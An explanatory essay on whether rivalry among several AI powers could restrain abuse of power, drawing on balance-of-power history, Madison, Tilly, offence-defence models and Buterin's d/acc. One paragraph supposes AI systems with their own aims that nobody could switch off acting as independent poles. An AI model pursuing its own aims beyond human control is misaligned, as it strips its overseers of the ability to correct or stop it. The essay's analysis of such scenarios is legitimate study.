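# Conditions under which a multipolar AI world could restrain abuse of power

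## What a multipolar AI world is and what counts as abuse of power

A multipolar AI world is one in which several powerful actors hold advanced AI and none can overrule all the others. The term comes from international relations, where polarity is the number of great powers. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five according to the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report. Supporters of a multipolar AI world hope the rivals will keep one another from abusing their power, while others think the rivalry itself is the danger. Both sides have to specify who the rivals are, what counts as abuse, and how one rival could stop another.

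### Who the poles could be

A pole is an actor strong enough in AI to refuse other actors' demands, even if it is weaker than the leader. It may be a state, a bloc of states or a company.

Scholars of great-power politics have never agreed on how strong a state must be to count as a pole. The Munich Security Conference describes one school that requires both economic and military weight, which only the United States and China have in sufficient measure. Another school requires only that more than two states hold significant power, so it also counts Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan and Russia. AI raises the same problem. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar because the United States produced forty notable models in 2024, while China produced fifteen and Europe three. The European Union, the Gulf states, India,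 Japan and South Korea hope to change that by leading in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, though Segal doubts that they can catch up if costs keep rising. Two poles are enough for each to have a rival, but they leave everyone else with very little choice.

So few actors qualify because compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, is expensive. Developers can measure compute in chips, electric power, or FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computation takes. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each use of the trained model then takes additional compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given moment, so a model can lose the label within months. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025),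 only a handful of companies can afford to train one, and only a few states, including the United States and China, have such companies.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough compute can then run and modify it on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Users therefore depend less on a pole, but they do not become poles themselves, because being able to run someone else's model falls far short of being able to train the next one.

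Companies are hard to classify. In *Corporate Geopolitics*, Csernatoni (2025) describes large technology firms as becoming geopolitical actors in their own right. The standard example involves satellites, not AI. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer recounts how Elon Musk's SpaceX kept Ukraine online in 2022 through its Starlink network. Musk then refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone strike on Russian naval assets, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Segal thinks AI companies could similarly cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

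Such a company therefore seems to be a pole in relation to a small state, but this is much less clear in relation to its own government. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, clashed with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company could refuse, but the Pentagon could punish it by designating it a supply chain risk, even while, as Segal notes, the US military was using Claude in operations in Iran. In China, according to Segal, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Bremmer worries more about the opposite arrangement, in which technology leaders capture the state and the two merge. A merger of company and state removes a potential check on power, whichever side is in control.

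Some writers also count AI systems themselves as poles. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes a milder version of this point, arguing that when many AI agents interact, power and risk are spread across so many actors that comparing one attacker with one defender leaves out much of what matters. The stronger version is that an AI system that had its own aims and that nobody could switch off would meet the definition of a pole as well as any state does. If several such systems came into conflict, humans might still decide the outcome by siding with one of them. That remains speculative, and a pole in the ordinary sense is still an organisation that people run.

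In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set a stricter standard for multipolarity than the number of poles: no single country runs the world, none dominates its neighbourhood, and each person has several backup options. A world divided among three blocs, each doing as it liked in its own region, would be multipolar by the usual count but not by Buterin's standard. His last requirement bears most directly on abuse, because a balance among governments may do nothing for a person who has only one government, or one AI supplier, to depend on.

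### Three abuses that rivalry might restrain

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power both within countries and between them. The difference matters because a rival has an obvious reason to resist an attack on itself but a much weaker reason to protect people ruled by someone else.

External abuse occurs when one pole conquers or coerces another pole or a weaker party abroad. The clearest AI-era examples so far are preparations for such acts. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that a China-based actor had used Claude to develop software for suppressing air defences, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. At one point the actor allegedly simulated a strike on twelve Taiwanese targets, including radar sites, missile sites and a command bunker. An actual strike of this kind would be external abuse. Anthropic used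 account details to link the actor to research bodies in China, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and objected to smears against the country.

Internal abuse occurs when a pole represses or dispossesses the people under its own control. It includes seizing power from inside, as in a "self-coup", where leaders already in office use their position to escape the limits on their power. The best-documented case of repression is Xinjiang, in the far west of China. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes "predictive policing" systems there that pool calls, payments, travel records, video and DNA to pick out people for the police to suspect before they have done anything. Administrators graded residents by risk, often on a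 100-point scale, and took points off for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. The authorities sent around a million people to camps and prisons. The Xinjiang government told the AP that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and targets no ethnic group.

Collusion is an agreement among poles to share the gains of abuse instead of checking one another. The nearest example, though a loose fit, comes from the same investigation, in which Kang found that American companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance firms despite repeated warnings from Congress. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, until sanctions stopped the work. In 2025 the US government stood to take 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's sales of H20 AI chips to China. Twenty former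 officials and security experts objected that the chips would end up with Chinese military and intelligence services.

Collusion can happen without a pact to repress anyone, and there was no such pact here. If each party earns more by trading than by objecting, ordinary sales contracts can lead to much the same result as a pact would. The companies that replied to the AP said they had followed the law, and Nvidia said it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance.

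### Four ways to restrain an abuser

Edward Gibbon argued in 1776 that a tyrant in a divided Europe would behave better than a Roman emperor. In his account, the modern tyrant is restrained by the example of his equals, fear of censure, the advice of his allies and worry about his enemies, and his victim can escape across a border (quoted in *Edward Gibbon on the Snowden Affair*, IR Folks from Times Past blog, 2013). Under Rome, "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly" (quoted in *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman*, Liberty Fund). Gibbon was describing monarchs, and it is for historians to judge whether past balances of power worked as well as he believed. Still, his account includes three of the four ways a rival can restrain an abuser: resisting it, exposing it and taking in its victims. The fourth is refusing to trade with it or supply it.

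Resistance means defending oneself or others, or threatening to retaliate. It is the basis of the "Multipolar Strategy" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which adapts the Cold War combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment to AI, on the view that states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. Resistance suits external abuse, where the rival is protecting itself. Using it against internal abuse means intervening in another power's territory, and few governments will take that risk to protect another country's people.

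Exposing abuse is an easier way to restrain it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the Taiwan allegation, is an example of a company exposing states. It describes surveillance operations that originated in China, Iran and west Africa, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says China, Iran Among Countries That Have Used AI*. But one company sees only its own customers, and attribution is hard. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language digest from anoni.net, notes that in one case Anthropic had only low confidence that the actor was a contractor for a state security agency. Exposure also works only on those who mind being exposed. The Xinjiang government responded to the AP partly by calling the United States "a true surveillance state".

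Giving victims refuge abroad protects those who leave and puts pressure on a ruler who needs them to stay. It also helps expose abuse. The AP's sources included an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany, and a farmer's daughter in exile in Japan. AI makes this refuge less safe. The operations that Anthropic reported targeted Hong Kong democrats, Tibetan and Falun Gong communities across Asia, and opponents of the Iranian government abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) ask AI companies to help stop governments from targeting people abroad in this way. According to the anoni.net digest of the paper, they argue that AI can now replace some of the linguists, trained analysts and software engineers these operations used to need. They also concede that Anthropic's report does not prove that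 the spying led to physical attacks.

The last way is withholding trade or technology. Its results have been mixed, and timing seems to explain much of this. One researcher told the AP that China's surveillance capability had been "close to zero" before American firms arrived, which suggests that refusing to sell then would have hindered Beijing a great deal. Sales slowed considerably only from 2019, after sanctions over Xinjiang, and by then Chinese companies could build on what they had bought and replace parts of it. The same problem is more acute with AI models. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* describes a domestic surveillance case in which the finished system ran entirely on local models, so although Anthropic banned the accounts, it could not switch the system off.

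### Madison's argument and what it assumes

Each of these methods needs a rival with a reason to use it. In *The Federalist 51*, James Madison (1788) gave the classic account of where such a reason comes from. He was defending the proposed US Constitution and wanted to explain how to stop one branch of government from taking over the others when written limits alone would not be enough.

Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the other branches, and should not depend on them for their pay. The people who run each branch also need lawful means of resisting encroachment and a personal motive for doing so. An official who wants to keep his own power will defend the powers of his office, and so "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". This doesn't require anyone to be virtuous, which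 is why people apply the argument to AI companies and rival states.

Madison's argument, however, depends on rivals holding offices under the same law. A president's veto stops a bill because Congress recognises the veto, but no such law governs both the United States and China. Madison also expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he proposed dividing it into two houses and strengthening the executive. No one is in a position to divide the strongest AI power in a similar way.

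Madison also assumes that people staff the offices. A department can resist because its officials have their own interests and can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of the department's work, it would have far fewer people whose ambitions could counter those of its leaders. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and described the other controls, including rivalry, as "auxiliary precautions".

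There is a further gap when the rivals are countries. Congress and the president govern the same citizens, so a Congress that defends its own powers may protect those citizens along the way. A foreign power that defends itself does nothing for the people under another pole unless their repression happens to threaten it. Madison's argument about collusion is also less encouraging than it first appears. He thought an unjust combination of the majority was improbable in a society with many interests and sects, but he was counting on a large republic full of factions, and five or six AI powers could collude more easily because they are so few.

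### Five conditions, and what "necessary" means

If there is no constitution to do this work, something else has to. Five conditions are candidates.

- Defence is cheaper than attack, so that a pole can hold out against a stronger one.
- Rival powers know roughly what the others can do, so that none can secretly build a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others and keep them from recovering.
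- Rulers still need the willing work, taxes, service or obedience of many people, who can therefore refuse.
- Access to compute is roughly equal, so that no pole pulls out of reach.
- Some means exists of enforcing shared rules, so that breaking them costs more than it gains even without a higher authority.

A condition is necessary if restraint always fails without it, so one clear case of restraint without the condition shows that it isn't necessary. A helpful condition only makes restraint more likely, and a few counterexamples don't disprove that. A sufficient condition guarantees restraint on its own, and none of the five seems to do so. Cheap defence, for instance, may keep foreign armies out but leave a government free to abuse its power at home.

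A condition can also be necessary for restraining one abuse but not another. Rulers' need for their people, for example, could be necessary for restraining internal abuse but do little to stop the conquest of a neighbour. Even if all five conditions are necessary, they might not be sufficient together, because poles that are secure, well informed and evenly matched are as well placed to collude as to check one another.

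## How well rival states have restrained one another in the past

Rival states have seldom been bound by a shared constitution, so their history is the closest available test of whether rivalry can restrain abuse without one. That history gives some support to the idea that rivals will resist a conqueror, but much less than balance-of-power theorists once claimed. Rivals have done even less to protect another ruler's subjects from abuse.

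### Waltz's theory of the balance of power

Kenneth Waltz gave the standard account of how rival states restrain one another in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states. No one has a duty to rescue a state that is about to lose its independence, so each has to look after itself. States that want to survive will therefore resist any state that threatens to dominate the rest (a would-be hegemon). They can form alliances against it (external balancing) or build up their own armies and economies (internal balancing), often by copying whatever made the leader strong. Waltz thought a balance of power would keep re-forming wherever states lived under anarchy and wished to survive, even if none of them valued the balance for its own sake.

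In Renaissance Italy, Naples, Milan and Florence allied mainly to stop Venice from growing. Venice was stronger than any one of them but much weaker than all three together. Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1*, a post on an international relations blog, quotes the historian Francesco Guicciardini on the alliance.

Many scholars in Waltz's realist school also expect conquest to eventually require too many resources. The political scientist Victoria Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, attributes the best version of this argument to Robert Gilpin. A state's power fades with distance from home, and conquered people resist and need governing, so each new conquest tends to take more resources and yield less, until further expansion ruins the conqueror.

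Both arguments concern only external abuse.

### The record outside Europe

Waltz meant his balance-of-power theory to hold in every period and region, but scholars had built it on European evidence. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) therefore tested it in other times and places. The eight case studies in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), cover the Fertile Crescent in the Iron Age, China's Warring States, ancient India, Greece and Persia, Rome during its rise, Mesoamerica before Columbus, and early modern East Asia.

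These cases, they write, ended "over and over again" in hegemony rather than balance. Assyria came to dominate the Fertile Crescent, Qin unified China, and Rome took control of the whole Mediterranean. Persia had more trouble expanding into Greece because the Hellespont and the Aegean stood in its way.

This is strong evidence against the claim that balances form automatically, but it is less informative about abuse. Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control by one state over another's foreign policy, which requires less than conquest. They count Ming China's suzerainty over Korea and Vietnam as hierarchy, although both countries kept their own rulers. A weaker state could lose control over its foreign policy and still escape most of the massacre and plunder found in this history.

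Threatened states often failed to combine, partly because of free-riding. Stopping a hegemon benefits every state it threatens, including those that contribute nothing, so each would like the others to do the fighting. States far from the hegemon can wait, while those next to it may decide that submitting on mild terms is safer than risking annihilation, and some will join the stronger side for a share of the spoils.

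States were also often unsure which power to fear. If several powers are trying to expand, an alliance against one of them can help another expand. A distant power may seem less dangerous than a slightly weaker neighbour, so a state may reasonably side with the distant power and realise too late that this was a mistake.

The remaining reason is that conquerors in agricultural societies, where land was the main source of wealth and power, became stronger with each war if they could govern and tax what they took. Kaufman and colleagues expect hegemony to come more easily where conquests add to power in this way. Rivals could in principle have copied the conqueror's methods, but reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

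In 2009 the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power, and he summarised his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thought the evidence contradicted the stronger versions of the theory, but he saw a case for a weak version that separates Kenneth Waltz's mechanisms from his predictions about the outcome. In that version, states under threat have reasons to arm and seek allies, but they may well lose anyway. Anyone who hopes that several AI powers will restrain one another can rely on the weak version at most.

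### Why Qin unified China and nobody unified Europe

Waltz cited China's Warring States as support for his balance-of-power theory. The states did check one another for about three centuries, but Qin eventually conquered the rest. Hui begins her account in 656 BCE, when the state of Qi led an alliance that checked its southern rival Chu. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Later Wei rose and overreached, and Qi defeated it. Qin, a western state that had long been one of the weaker powers, completed its conquest in 221 BCE.

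Hui's explanation begins with the reforms Qin introduced from 356 BCE. Qin gave land to all registered men and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. It conscripted them, rewarded victory with land and honours, and punished desertion with torture or death. Officials chosen on merit replaced the nobility, in a hierarchy that reached down to individual households. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

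This made Qin much more aggressive. Between 656 and 357 BCE, it started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Other states responded with alliances only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively.

The six states that Qin eventually conquered were busy fighting one another, and 27 of the same 95 wars were attacks among them. For decades Qi looked like the greater danger. Qin encouraged this view by turning the alliance-builders against Qi, which a coalition crushed in 284 BCE. Qin became unmistakably the main threat only after that, when most of the other states were already too weak to catch up.

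Qin also used deceit and bribery to weaken its rivals' alliances. In 312 BCE it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi, but handed over only six *li* after Chu did so. The furious king of Chu attacked Qin twice and lost badly, while Qi stood by. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in the commander's home state, Wei, to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne, and Wei's king dismissed him. Hui thinks balancing against Qin might still have succeeded until then.

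Europe's early would-be hegemons, France and the Habsburg dynasty, were far less effective. Instead of building an administration that could tax and conscript their own people, they hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices. Hui calls these "self-weakening expedients". Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late, lenders took control of future tax revenue, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed public money. Neither side could finish off the other, mainly because both were weak. Revolutionary France then replaced much of this with universal conscription, national taxes and promotion on merit. By 1810 Napoleon had come close to repeating Qin's success.

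Kaufman and colleagues report a rival explanation from the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers, above all Russia and later the United States, kept entering from outside to restore the balance. Other scholars put more weight on shared norms, arguing that European rulers belonged to a society of states that approved of balance and, unlike Qin, rarely slaughtered defeated armies. Hui accepts that norms may explain some of this restraint, but notes that European rulers also needed defeated states as allies. She adds that Europeans used brutal methods against colonised peoples, so whatever norms they had did not protect everyone.

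Two cases that differ in almost everything cannot settle the question, but Napoleon's career provides some evidence. By 1800 France had become better at raising men and money, and it was suddenly able to conquer much of the continent even though Europe's geography had not changed. This supports Hui's explanation. But Napoleon met disaster in Russia, one of Dehio's outside powers, so both explanations are probably partly right.

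If Hui is even partly right, incompetent government was a major reason Europe stayed balanced. Kaufman and colleagues likewise expect a state system to change quickly when someone develops a better way of administering territory. AI could be such a development if it made taxing, supplying and policing a conquered population much cheaper, and the order in which states acquired it would then matter a lot.

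### The partitions of Poland

Even successful balancing protects only the states that take part in it. By the eighteenth century Prussia and Russia had strengthened themselves through administrative reform, and Austria had done so half-heartedly. Hui notes that the three states then colluded to partition Poland.

The first partition of Poland came out of a dispute over the balance of power. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russian gains in the Balkans would upset the balance between Austria and Russia. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three would take land from Poland, and in 1772 they did. None of them gained too much on the others, but Poland lost nearly a third of its territory.

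Poland then tried to do what Waltz's theory recommends. It made a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a new constitution in 1791 to strengthen its government. Russia invaded the following year. Prussia refused to help and in 1793 joined Russia in taking more Polish land. In 1795 the three neighbours divided what was left, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

International relations scholars call this kind of arrangement compensation, which Kaufman and colleagues describe as a way for great powers to maintain their relative position when one of them expands. The three governments were preserving a balance among themselves, and they found it less harmful to themselves to do so by dividing Poland than by fighting one another. It is therefore misleading to treat the partitions as a breakdown of the balance of power.

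### What rivalry did for a ruler's own subjects

Subjects could benefit from a divided world if they could leave. In 1685 Louis XIV of France revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given legal protection to the country's Protestants, the Huguenots. He also forbade them to emigrate, but well over 100,000 did. Within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia issued an edict offering them land, tax exemptions and their own churches. Brandenburg had lost much of its population in the Thirty Years' War, and its ruler wanted skilled workers and taxpayers as well as fellow Protestants. England and the Dutch Republic took in many more Huguenots.

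Leaving France protected the Huguenots who got out, but it did not restrain Louis XIV very much. He kept his policy even though he lost merchants, craftsmen and soldiers to his enemies. Most Huguenots stayed in France and had to convert or worship in secret, and the crown did not restore even their basic civil status until 1787. Gibbon's argument that victims can flee a tyrant therefore explains how people escape abuse better than it explains how rulers are deterred from it.

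Rivalry could also help people who stayed, because wars are expensive. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers created much of the modern state while trying to pay for wars. They needed soldiers, money and supplies, which their subjects resisted handing over. Rulers used force, but they also bargained, and over several centuries they conceded representative assemblies, courts that could hear complaints and, eventually, wider political rights.

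The terms rulers agreed to depended heavily on what they needed and who had it. Rulers who relied on commercial wealth had to bargain with merchants, who could hide or move their money. Russia's rulers extracted men and grain through landlords, and rewarded the landlords with greater power over their serfs. The expedients Hui describes fit the same pattern, since kings who borrowed from financiers ended up making concessions to them.

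Qin is harder to reconcile with the view that military competition makes rulers gentler. Because it needed farmers and soldiers, Qin gave ordinary men land and a chance of promotion, but it also built a government that could reach into every household. One estimate that Hui cites puts the tax burden at nearly two-thirds of household output. After the competition ended, the First Emperor still pushed into new frontiers and imposed such heavy service and taxes that rebellions broke out after his death, and the dynasty fell in 206 BCE. His subjects still had some power over him because he needed their work, but they could use it only by revolting.

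Where people could neither leave nor bargain, foreign rivals usually did little. In 1932 and 1933, a famine caused largely by Soviet policy killed millions of people, many of them in Ukraine. The government kept taking grain and ordered the police to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. No rival power intervened, and in November 1933 the United States opened diplomatic relations with Moscow.

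Sovereignty, the principle that a government has authority within its own borders, gave states a respectable reason not to intervene against abuses in other countries, though self-interest was often enough to deter them. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge killed or starved well over a million people after 1975. Vietnam overthrew the regime in 1979, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks on its territory. China, which saw Vietnam as an ally of its Soviet rival, responded by invading northern Vietnam. For balance-of-power reasons, China and the United States also helped the ousted government keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, despite its abuses.

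### Which of these restraints needed people

Tilly's mechanism depends most obviously on human labour, so it would weaken if AI systems and robots could supply most of what rulers need.

To escape, the Huguenots needed both a way out of France and a country that wanted them. Brandenburg welcomed them partly because it wanted their skills. If human skills lost much of their value, refugees would have to rely more on sympathy or shared belief. These also motivated some hosts in 1685, but they have rarely been enough to open a border to everyone who wanted to cross it.

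Restraints on conquest seem to depend less on people, since a state can fear a neighbour and seek allies whether people or machines do the fighting. But some of the difficulties that held conquerors back came from relying on human soldiers. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, and occupying armies had to garrison hostile towns. An attacker with obedient machines would avoid some of these difficulties, though a defender with similar machines could also benefit.

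When three governments agreed to divide Poland, they compared their own gains and gave the inhabitants no say. AI powers could therefore strike a similar bargain even if they no longer needed human workers.

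## Defence that is cheaper than attack

Threatened states have often failed to unite against a conqueror until it was too late. They would need allies less if defence were cheap enough for each to hold out alone. A weaker pole could then refuse a stronger one's demands, and the stronger one would have less reason to make them. Whether this is realistic depends on how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given defence, which differs a great deal between cyber, biological and conventional military attacks.

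### Measuring the offence-defence balance

Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumes the ratio stays fixed as budgets grow, so that defeating a $2 million defence would take exactly $6 million. The definition also treats every attack as a complete success or failure, whereas a cyberattack on a power grid might shut down only part of it.

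They describe the balance with a function instead. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S how successful the attack is. The expected success is then

E[S] = F(A, D).

Investment can mean money, troops or lost welfare. Success could be the area of land captured, or simply 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. To get a ratio out of the function, choose a level of success S* and find the least that the attacker could invest and still expect to reach it. The "ratio-for-success" divides the defender's investment by that amount:

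R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}.

In the Lynn-Jones example R is 1/3, and a higher value means that attack is easier. R depends on D, so the balance can shift just because both sides spend more. R also applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a country that is almost impossible to occupy may still be very easy to bombard.

Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article on the security dilemma founded this field, thought attack could be easy either because money spent on attacking achieves more than money spent on defending, or because a state gains a lot by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the second of these, first-strike advantage, is a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Suppose two states can each defend cheaply against invasion, and invading would ruin either of them, but each could destroy the other's missiles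 on the ground. In a crisis, both would still have a reason to fire first.

Jervis expected states to feel threatened when attacking is easy, and so to be more inclined to attack preventively. Others have questioned this. James Fearon suggested that easy conquest might deter cautious leaders by making the results of war less predictable.

### How growing investment favours attack, then defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe model a defended border as a row of points where an attacking army might try to break through. Defenders fight from cover, so the attacker needs a larger force than theirs to get through at any point, and only so many soldiers and vehicles can be useful in one place. Because the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, it does best to spread its forces evenly, while the attacker does best to concentrate its own.

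Their formula can be applied to two equal armies on a border with ten points, where the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage. One unit is the largest force that fits at one point. If each army has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. If each army has two or three units, 1.2 get through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the largest force that fits there.

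France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They find the same pattern in cyberattacks that use zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. If a system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to end up with

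E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. It should appear wherever a fully defended point is safe and defenders can cover every point if they spend enough, but any remaining gap is useful to the attacker. AI matters here because it can greatly increase how many flaws both sides find, or how many drones they can fly, without changing these conditions.

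### Ten flaws and slow patching

Often an attacker needs only one way in. As an illustration, take a program with ten flaws, and let each side find any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that at least one of the ten is useful is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

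Suppose a system has ten flaws, the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw independently with probability p, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw the defender missed. The attacker's chance of getting in is about 9% when p is 0.01, 94% when p is 0.5, and 9% again when p is 0.99. If better AI raises p equally for both sides, it helps attackers until p reaches 0.5 and defenders after that. When each side finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker still gets in 61% of the time.

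These figures hold only if the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds. If it repairs only a share r of them in time, the chance that a given flaw is useful rises to p(1 − rp).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attack succeeds if defender fixes all it finds in time | If it fixes nine in ten | If it fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
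| 90% | 61% | 85% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% | over 99% |

If the defender finds flaws but fixes half or fewer of them in time, the attacker's chances keep rising until both sides find every flaw. So a defender that has excellent tools for finding flaws but is slow to fix them may be worse off than when neither side had the tools.

The attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of flaws. With a thousand flaws instead of ten, the attacker is almost certain to succeed at p = 0.99, even with instant repairs, and p has to reach 0.9999 before that chance falls back to about one in ten. However, the example assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

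### Buterin's argument for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin has made the best-known political case for cheaper defence. He calls his programme d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His argument in *d/acc* (2025) is roughly as follows.

1. Some technologies help people protect themselves more than they help people do harm, and developers can choose to build those first.
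2. Where attack is easy, everyone lives under a constant risk of catastrophe or of war of all against all.
3. That situation tends to end with the strongest actor in charge, often someone who has set himself up as everyone's protector and then stays at the top for good.
4. Where defence is easy, people don't need such a protector, so decentralised and democratic societies do best there.
5. People who want such societies should therefore speed up defensive technology, provided that it doesn't hand more power to central authorities.

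His examples include wastewater monitoring, indoor air filters, more secure software and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. He prefers developing such defences to slowing technology down in general, because whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He would still accept some regulation of AI if superintelligence were close.

The history of Qin and other empires that ended systems of rival states gives the third premise some support. But the premise does not always hold, since the European rulers Charles Tilly described had to bargain with their subjects to pay for wars. Whether a protector becomes a tyrant seems to depend at least partly on what he needs from the people he protects.

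The fourth premise has a bigger problem, because strong defences also protect repressive rulers. A medieval castle kept out rival lords and helped its owner dominate the peasants around it. Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's rule in 1979 by overrunning most of Cambodia within weeks. If Cambodia's government had been able to defend itself cheaply, the killing might well have continued. North Korea's rulers have nuclear weapons and a great deal of artillery within range of Seoul, so they have much less to fear from any country that might want to rescue their people.

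Buterin wants defence "like in democratic Switzerland" and in Zomia, the uplands of south-east Asia where people long lived outside the control of lowland states. He explicitly rejects the model of lords and castles. On this view, a defence counts only if small groups can use it without relying on a central authority.

This answers the objection but considerably narrows the programme. An air filter or an encrypted messaging app passes the test because a household can use either without anyone's permission, but missile submarines and most other defences that keep one great power from conquering another do not. Small-group defences may therefore help against internal abuse while leaving protection from external abuse to armies and governments. Even against internal abuse they are limited, because encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't help someone whom the police force to unlock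 a phone.

### Why there is no single balance

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the idea that inventing more defensive technology will by itself make the world defence-dominant. It mainly argues that every pair of rivals has at least two offence-defence balances, one for each direction of attack.

The essay imagines two countries, Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland must spend three times as much to invade it as Nationplace spends on defence, a balance of 3:1. But Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so Nationplace needs only a sixth of what Countryland must spend to defend itself. That balance is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives the *compound balance*:

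3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, or 1:2.

A result below one favours attack. Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but twice as bad at defending against an attack from Nationplace, so it may prefer to strike first. Nationplace is good at both but better at attacking. Both countries therefore have some reason to attack, even though Nationplace has a strong natural defence.

If Countryland fortifies its border with a wall and the 1:6 balance becomes 1:1, the compound balance rises to 3:1 and both countries have reason to stay on the defensive. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used because the disease might spread back across the border. The wall makes that less likely and so makes the weapon more usable. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is then as bad as 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound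 balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4. On that rough measure, Countryland's wall has made the system as a whole offence-dominant.

The essay concedes that nobody knows the right way to average such balances. The compound balance also hides who is in danger, because it multiplies the separate balances. Balances of 3:1 and 1:6 give the same product as balances of 1:1 and 1:2, but a country that faces a 1:6 balance is far easier to coerce than one that faces 1:2. Each pole's balance as a defender probably matters more for restraining abuse than the product does. The essay's criticism still holds against anyone who labels a technology "defensive" without asking whom it defends against and what its owner could do once protected.

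### Cyber conflict

Scholars have argued for decades over whether cyber conflict favours attackers, and more seem to think it does than think it doesn't. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for each side. An attacker needs only one success and can choose its target and when to strike, but a defender designs the network, can watch what happens on it and can prepare to recover from damage. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and finds no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole.

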